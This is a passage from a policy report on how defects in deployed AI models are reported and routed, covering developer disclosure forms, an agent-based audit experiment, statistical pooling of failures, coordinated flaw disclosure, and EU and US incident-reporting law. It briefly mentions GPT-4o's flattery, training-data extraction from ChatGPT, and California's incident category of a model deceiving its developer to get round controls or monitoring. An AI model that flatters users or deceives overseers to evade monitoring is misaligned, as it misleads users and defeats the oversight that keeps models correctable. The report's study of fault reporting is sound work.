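Developers of open models and serving software also accept issues on public code repositories. This works well for software faults, as when Moonshot and vLLM worked together on Kimi K2, because anyone can try to reproduce the fault and propose a fix. Public issues are much less suitable for a shop's complaint about how a model handled a refund, because the shop can't publish its customer's conversation.

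Several developers also have forms for outsiders who find flaws, some with a bug bounty, a payment for finding a security hole. Longpre and colleagues compared four of these forms as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026:

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports | After submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Content that breaks policy or expectations | 6–9 | No | No process found for sharing or publishing reports |
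| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Bugcrowd sorts reports and coordinates the response |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Coordinated disclosure |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Security vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Possible bounty and coordinated disclosure |

Three of the four forms are for security vulnerabilities, so a false refund promise doesn't belong on them. OpenAI's content form is the closest match, but it offers the reporter the least. Google sends reports about content to separate channels. Anthropic has had an invitation-only bounty for model safety as well as security.

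*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 96 AI vendors with no disclosure channel, not even an email address for security reports, and seven that refused reports about AI. The seven included Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which are better known for their own services than for making models. A user's report of a fault can therefore fail to reach the deployer, and so never get to the model's developer.

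Developers that welcome feedback may not say what they do with it. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya rated developers' practices as of November 2024. They rated developers "high" for telling people how to send feedback, but "low" for explaining what happens afterwards and for giving people an incentive to send it.

People who get no answer can complain in public. The Claude and GPT-4o complaints show that this can work when thousands of users notice the same fault, but it is unreliable for rarer ones. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said that people either emailed flaws quietly to the developer and heard nothing more, or posted them on social media, and that neither approach ensured a repair.

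### What downstream developers do about faults

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build products on models trained by others, for about an hour each. They surveyed another 86 and compared the responses with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They counted unreliable model answers as a safety matter, along with bias, privacy breaches and misuse, so the study covers most behavioural defects.

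The fifteen practices identified in the interviews included testing the model, filtering its output and consulting lawyers. They did not include reporting a fault to the model's developer, even though the researchers had asked what people would do after finding a problem in a deployed product. One interviewee's team first checked whether it had made a mistake in fine-tuning, and sometimes changed the prompt. Eight of the 18 interviewees relied on their model and workflow suppliers to follow safe practices.

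The survey asked how often people used eight of these practices, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical task). Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and 12.8 per cent of respondents never did it. The most common practice, checking data quality, scored only 3.25, so the range was narrow. Still, a deployer that doesn't ask its users about faults will have few to pass on to developers.

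There were many faults to report. Half of the 874 incidents involved an unreliable model, and about a third involved harmful, biased or inappropriate output.

The study was about safety work in general, so some participants may have contacted a developer without mentioning it. The researchers approached 667 people through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but only 17 booked an interview and 13 turned up. The other five participants came from the researchers' own contacts. The results are a reasonable guide to what such developers think of doing, but not to the share of faults that go unreported.

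### Why reports go unsent or get lost

The best evidence of a fault is usually a customer's conversation, which the deployer may have no right to share. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that logs can contain personal data, and that a company may have promised its business customers not to reveal how they use its product. A host that wants to collect feedback for the developer may also lack a contract that allows it. The shop can sometimes avoid sharing the original conversation by rewriting it with an invented name and order number, then checking that the assistant still makes the false promise.

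Deployers also have reason to fear blame. After the Air Canada case, a shop might hesitate to put in writing that its assistant misleads customers. Pratt and Tanjaya heard repeatedly about "finger-pointing" between companies that had never agreed who was responsible for what. A developer's terms of service may add to this fear if they forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, because replaying one request 150 times could look like either. The wording of a report form can also put people off. When Longpre and colleagues tested a draft of their own form, some people thought the label "policy violations" made the reporter seem to admit wrongdoing, so the researchers changed it to "potential policy violations".

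The shop has little financial reason to keep trying to report the fault. It can probably stop the false promises in an afternoon by adding a line to its prompt. A proper report takes longer, earns nothing unless the fault counts as a security vulnerability, and helps the shop's competitors as much as the shop.

Reports often fail because the developer cannot reproduce the fault. In the survey, 83 per cent agreed that monitoring and maintaining a model was a challenge, and the interviewees had mentioned trouble reproducing faults as part of it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, the mode it was in, how the customer reached it and from which country. Most forms have a field for the model's name but collect the other details only as free text, or not at all.

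### How much of a fault's origin survives a chain of reports

A user reports a defect to the shop, the shop passes the report to its host, and the host passes it to the developer. Each may add an opinion about the cause. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) used AI agents in place of companies to test how these opinions affect the final diagnosis.

Six agents handled an order in turn, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods in a shop. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent saw only its own company's information, then filed a report saying whether it had noticed a problem, what kind, and which step it suspected. The report also included free-text observations. Another model, acting as auditor, had to name the step where the fault began, which guessing would get right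 20 per cent of the time.

Arslan ran 57,600 of these episodes with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents and the same number with Claude Haiku 4.5, half of them with no fault planted. The main analysis compared how the auditor did with the agents' reports and with the original documents:

| Agents | Accuracy from reports | Accuracy from documents | Information from reports | Information from documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
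| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.0% | 63.9% | 0.065 bits | 1.073 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | 63.3% | 0.809 bits | 1.057 bits |

Picking out one of five equally likely steps takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. The documents provided almost half of that in both cases. GPT-4.1 mini's reports provided almost none, partly because the agents nearly always suspected the first step when a record was missing.

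The auditor mostly repeated what the agents suspected. When no GPT-4.1 mini agent had named the true step, the auditor found it in 4.1 per cent of episodes, far worse than guessing. It found the step in 60.3 per cent of the same episodes when it worked from their documents.

Arslan then deleted a single item from each report, the suspected step, and left the observations alone:

| Agents | Had any agent named the true step? | Accuracy with the suspicion | Accuracy without it |
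|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, deleting the suspicion raises the auditor's accuracy by 41.2 points when the agents miss the true step and lowers it by 14.7 when they find it, so the net effect depends on how often they miss it. The gain and loss balance when the agents miss the true step in a share *w* of episodes, where 41.2*w* = 14.7(1 − *w*), which gives *w* ≈ 0.26. The Haiku figures also give a break-even share of about a quarter. Haiku's agents missed the true step in 27 per cent of episodes, close to that share, so the deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy with them.

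When an agent raised the alarm in an episode with no fault, the auditor named an innocent company 34.4 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6 per cent with Haiku. In the 7,996 episodes where every agent stayed silent, it never accused anyone.

The experiment was originally designed to test whether shared responsibility makes agents less likely to raise an alarm as the chain grows longer, and it found no such effect. The deletion was an exploratory follow-up. In later tests, removing wrong suspicions helped again, both with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors and in a simulated software business. In the software business, however, removing correct suspicions no longer did clear harm.

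Arslan warns that none of this is evidence about human organisations, but it resembles what happened with Takata, whose customers limited their recalls to the batches that Takata suspected. As an easy precaution, a deployer can put its evidence and its theory of the cause in separate parts of a report, so that the developer's engineers can look at the evidence first.

### Why pooling matters

A single deployer may have nothing to report because it cannot detect the fault. Suppose a base model makes a certain false promise in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. A deployer with 10,000 conversations a month already has about 100 failures from other causes, such as outdated documents and broken tools, and the false promise adds about 5. If failures occur independently, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100), so an increase of 5 is hard to distinguish from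 chance.

If 200 such shops put their counts together, the result is very different:

| | One shop | 200 shops |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Usual failures | 100 | 20,000 |
| Chance variation | 10 | 141 |
| Extra failures from the fault | 5 | 1,000 |
| Extra failures ÷ chance variation | 0.5 | 7.1 |

The extra failures grow in proportion to the number of shops, *n*, but chance variation grows only with √*n*. The ratio in the last row is therefore 0.5√*n*. It reaches 3 with 36 shops, and a ratio that high is hard to attribute to chance.

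These invented figures are for shops that all use the same version of the model, have the fault equally often, count failures in the same way, know their usual failure rate and report every failure. If the shops reported only a tenth of their failures, the fault would add 100 to the usual 2,000. Chance variation would be about 45, so the ratio of added failures to chance variation would fall to 2.2.

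Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A holiday rush that raised ordinary failures by 5 per cent in every shop would also add 1,000 failures, and pooling alone could not distinguish it from the fault. Comparing these shops with others that use a different base model might separate the two, since the rush would affect both groups.

Sorting failures by type can help as much as adding more shops. If 5 of the shop's usual 100 failures are false refund promises, the fault doubles that number to 10. A count of 5 varies by chance by only about 2, so one shop might notice the increase by itself. But shops can combine their counts only if they agree on what a false refund promise is.

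*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a system in which people report individual experiences and an administrator watches for patterns over time. The system is modelled on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Patterns in the reports, more than any single report, would lead to action, such as reverting to the previous version of an AI model.

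### Proposals for a shared channel

Software companies already handle security holes through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the hole before publishing. For example, researchers who discovered in 2023 that they could make ChatGPT reproduce its training data gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, wanted to extend this routine to flaws of every kind, but saw that this would be difficult because models are expected to make some mistakes. One missed email does not show that a spam filter is flawed, and even thousands may call only for an update to its training data. A report of a reliable way to get past the filter is much more useful to the filter's maker.

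They therefore proposed judging each report against an extended model card, in which the developer states what the model is for, how well it should perform and which weaknesses the developer does not intend to fix. Suppose a developer promised in the card that the model would contradict a policy in its instructions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies. A shop that measured 1 in 2,000 would have a flaw to report, if it had chosen its test conversations fairly.

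The reporter would submit the inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. Software would confirm the fault and repeat the check on later versions in case the fault returned. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer would not show the reporter. Appeals matter most for closed models, where the developer may be the only party able to verify the fault and may also have the most to lose by admitting it.

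The weak point is that the developer writes the card and could avoid most reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral's card for one of its base models was too sparse for the process, because Mistral expected others to adapt the model. They proposed a "common use" clause, which would make any widespread use of a model reportable even if the developer had never listed it.

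The following year, a larger group of 34 authors proposed a broader system, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A standard flaw report would identify the system, give the time, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, it would also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The shop's replay counts would suit this requirement, but a single screenshot of a false refund promise would not be enough.

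Each developer would run a disclosure programme that accepted safety flaws as well as security holes, let people report anonymously, and kept in touch with them during the repair. The developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed the programme's rules, and could offer bounties. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw, including data suppliers, developers, hosts and deployers. It would also decide how long to keep sensitive flaws from the public.

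Longpre and Appel mainly had independent researchers in mind. A deployer, by contrast, has a contract with the developer and real conversations to draw on, but also customers to protect. Anonymity is less useful to a deployer because if it sends the session records that make a fault easy to trace, the developer will know whose account they came from.

### What has been adopted

Cattell and colleagues' scheme was tested in 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference. Participants received detailed model cards and wrote statistical reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues say the trial showed that the process was feasible. But it was one event with willing participants, and a busy developer might treat an outside panel's ruling very differently.

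In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a demonstration of FLARE-AI, a working tool that implements the standard report (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). A reporter completes between six and 30 fields. The tool then produces a file that other software can read, and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* compares FLARE-AI with VINCE, the university's existing platform for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

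OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the tool's design, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The tool's effect on reporting or repairs was still a question for future research, as was how to extend it to flaws that spread from a base model through fine-tuning or an API, which concern deployers most.

FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports. This protects reporters and avoids creating a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal, but it also prevents the tool from adding up failures across 200 shops. Someone who receives the reports would have to do that, and would also need each shop's total number of conversations. The coordination centre could have taken on this job, and its proponents were in talks about a pilot in April 2025. FLARE-AI does only part of the centre's routing work and none of its other work.

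### Objections to a shared channel

A channel open to everyone could overwhelm developers with weak reports. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that people would submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Asking for a measured failure rate would also discourage casual complaints, but it would discourage some good reports too, because measuring a rare fault takes many replays and a small company may give up. It might be better to accept and count reports of single failures, and require measurements only from people who want an individual reply.

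Reports take time both to file and to process. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted long ones. The form that MITRE, a US non-profit, uses for AI incidents has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more with separate forms, so a single submission would save reporters time. It would help less with the work of small developers and deployers that have to process the reports. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 74 per cent of respondents said they lacked money and time for safety work, and 83 per cent said they lacked staff.

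There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a fault. FLARE-AI accepts violations of an "implicit" policy, which is open to dispute, and existing databases categorise harms differently. Model cards would settle some disputes, but only about matters the developer chose to include. A deployer can avoid some of these disputes by including its own rule in the report, such as a thirty-day limit on returns. The developer can then check whether the model received the rule and broke it, without having to judge whether the rule is sensible.

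Fear of bad publicity is probably a stronger obstacle than any of these, but staying silent also puts a company's reputation at risk. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good public statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

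The hardest objection to answer is that developers may find faults sooner by monitoring their own services. A developer that hosts a closed model already has its customers' traffic in one place, so it doesn't need report forms to collect it. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within three days, partly from early usage. But Anthropic took weeks to explain the faults in Claude, although complaints arrived throughout. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers publish little about what they find through monitoring, so outsiders cannot tell which case is typical.

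Monitoring has limits that making it faster would not remove. Moonshot cannot monitor Kimi K2 on another company's servers. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed. A system that scans millions of chats will miss a polite, fluent promise of a refund after seven weeks unless it can check the promise against the shop's returns policy.

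## Legal duties to report in the European Union and the United States

Deployers often have little reason to report faults voluntarily, but some governments have made certain reports compulsory. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes the broadest duties, which apply to companies that use or sell AI systems as well as those that train models. But it does not require a company that builds on someone else's model to tell the model's developer about a fault, and the EU has postponed the main duties on deployers until at least December 2027. Laws in California and New York apply only to developers of the largest models and cover only extreme events.

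In the AI Act's terms, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. This includes most companies that build products on a rented model. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses such a system in its work, so a shop that builds and runs its own refund assistant is both. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, which do not include refund assistants.

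### Reporting a biased hiring tool

Suppose that in 2028 an employer screens job applications with a tool from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool on a foundation model rented from a developer. The employer notices that the tool gives low scores to well-qualified applicants with foreign names. The foundation model causes this, but nobody knows that yet.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer's duties depend on how serious the problem is. If the employer has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor or distributor and the national market surveillance authority "without undue delay". If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months, which would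 help anyone trying to replay the failure later.

A serious incident is a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Biased hiring falls under fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the vendor does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the vendor's duty to report.

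*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the vendor to report an incident to the authority as soon as it finds a causal link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The vendor can send an incomplete report first. The 15 days may also start when the employer becomes aware, so an employer that waited ten days before contacting the vendor could leave the vendor only five days to report.

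Companies still have some room to delay reporting. A serious incident is defined as one that the system led to, so a vendor can argue that it was not aware of an incident until it connected the harm to its tool. US carmakers have similar room under their five-day deadline.

After reporting, the vendor must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. According to the European Commission, such alterations can include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. The vendor can comply by running its swap tests on a separate copy of the tool. But it only rents the base model, and this rule doesn't stop the developer from updating that model in the meantime.

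### Where the report can stop

The authority that receives the vendor's report has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission. Neither the vendor nor the authority has to inform the developer of the base model. The Commission's AI Office supervises model developers and could pass the information on to the developer, but Article 73 does not require this. If the vendor adds a filter that satisfies the authority, other vendors' tools built on the same model may continue to mark down the same applicants.

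The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, created a more direct reporting route, but only where the model's developer and the high-risk system's vendor belong to the same company or corporate group. In those cases, the company or group generally reports serious incidents straight to the AI Office.

A contract could close the gap. Article 25 will require the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer will give the vendor to comply with the Act. A vendor with enough bargaining power could add a clause that commits the developer to investigating fault reports, but the article does not require one. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A literal reading would therefore require the developer of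 a freely downloadable model to have an agreement with every vendor that puts it into a high-risk system.

Under Article 25, a company can also become a provider by putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary product for a high-risk purpose. An employer that ranked applicants with a general chatbot would therefore have a provider's duties as well as its own. The chatbot's maker would have to tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out these duties and introduced fines for breaching them. But the maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

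### What the model's developer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that intend to build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. A confirmed tendency to give lower scores to people with foreign names therefore arguably belongs in that documentation. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

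artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds a reporting duty for developers of systemic-risk models. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". A developer cannot report an incident it has not heard about, so the value of this duty depends partly on what reaches it from downstream.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with EU rules. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the code must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream companies, users and others a clear channel for reporting them. This channel is the closest the EU rules come to connecting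 the vendor with the developer, but the vendor does not have to use it.

A developer's report to the authorities has to cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The developer sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report's deadline depends on the harm, and mostly matches the vendor's:

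| Harm | Vendor of a high-risk system | Developer that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
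| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Commission has also published a template for developers' reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies that fear blame.

A vendor that gets no help from the developer can complain to the European Commission under Article 89. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only alleged breaches of the rules for model developers. Biased scores are not a breach in themselves, so the vendor would have to allege, for example, that the developer had left a known limitation out of its documentation. *Article 89* requires the complaint to set out the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting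 a breach. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. The employer can use this channel only if it also counts as a provider.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

A company that fine-tunes a model could become the provider of a new one, with its own duties under Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company cannot determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other.

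A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the shop fine-tunes all the weights once on 20,000 old conversations of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, it uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become a model provider.

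The test is easy to apply and spares small companies much paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on some 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated questions. A fine-tuner that caused a similar change would owe no model documentation to companies that built on its version, so those companies might have only the original developer's account of how the model behaves.

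### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The later date below applies to AI in products, such as lifts and toys, that already have their own EU safety rules.

| Article | Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
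| 25 | Written agreements and help for new providers | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers report risks and serious incidents | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | Formally applies, but probably has no effect yet |
| 53 | Developers document their models for downstream companies | Applies |
| 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models report serious incidents | Applies |
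| 89 | Downstream providers can complain to the Commission | Applies |

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus kept that date for Article 73 but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 probably covers no systems.

Developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

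Many hiring tools may be exempt from the European Union's rules even after December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model of system, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged tool to new customers. It is unclear whether replacing the base model counts as a significant design change. If it does, a vendor could lose its exemption by switching to a model with fewer faults.

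### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

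- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

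A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. A model deceiving its developer is the only kind of incident the developer must report before anyone is harmed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law and is aimed at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

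Neither law requires deployers or fine-tuners to report what they see unless they are also frontier developers. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, so a deployer can send one, but only about the same extreme incidents.

### Most behavioural defects fall below the thresholds

Under the Commission's draft guidance, misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour can all count as malfunctions. The vendor of a high-risk system has to report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms. The draft counts a breach of fundamental rights as such a harm only if it significantly interferes with people's rights "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender would qualify, as would a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission argues that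 without this threshold, authorities would receive many reports that need no action.

The employer may not be able to tell when it has crossed this threshold. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30 per cent of applicants with local names and 24 per cent of equally qualified applicants with foreign names. The employer would need about 850 applicants in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Many employers will see only a few puzzling rejections. The vendor could combine results from all its customers, but only if the customers share their results.

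Invented answers are less likely to qualify. If an AI system invented a finding in a medical scan and the resulting wrong treatment seriously harmed a patient, that would fit the definition of a serious incident. But medical device makers already report such harm under other EU rules, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The shop's false refund promise does not qualify because the assistant is not high-risk and a disputed refund is not serious harm to property.

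If a fault like GPT-4o's flattery seriously damaged someone's mental health, the developer might have to report it under Article 55, which is not limited to high-risk systems. Without harm of that kind, developers would not have to report the flattery, the serving bugs in Claude or the tool-call failures in Kimi K2 as serious incidents. All of these faults are far below the American thresholds.

### Whether to regulate downstream developers directly

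*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers whether companies that modify foundation models should have legal duties of their own. It covers companies that fine-tune a model or build software around it to extend what it can do, but not those that use a model as it is. It focuses on changes that make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards.

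The case for directly regulating companies that modify foundation models is that rules for the original developer can fail after a modification. The developer cannot predict every change, and if its safeguards prove ineffective, a regulator with power only over the developer cannot intervene. Direct rules could require the companies that modify models to test them for new dangers and report incidents.

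However, downstream developers are numerous, varied and spread around the world. A single set of rules would suit few of them, and the cost would fall hardest on small companies. Downstream developers may also know too little about the underlying model to find the dangers they are meant to look for. The original developers generally have more money and expertise, which makes them easier to regulate effectively.

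One alternative is to make the original developers responsible for limiting risky modifications, though they might forbid useful ones too. Another is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, which would keep regulation narrow but might not reduce the risks enough. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, some duties for the original developers, and targeted rules for downstream companies that could still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

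These arguments apply only partly to ordinary behavioural defects. A shop that adds a prompt and a returns policy to a model has hardly made it more dangerous, so there is little reason to make it test for new hazards. There is more reason to make it report faults, because it often sees them first, whether or not it caused them. But a broad duty to report would burden small companies, and many would mistake faults in their own integration for defects in the model.

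A narrower rule could require vendors to send the base model's developer a copy of any serious incident report they file with an authority. This would add little work, since the vendor would already have written the report. The rule would still not cover most of the faults that deployers see.
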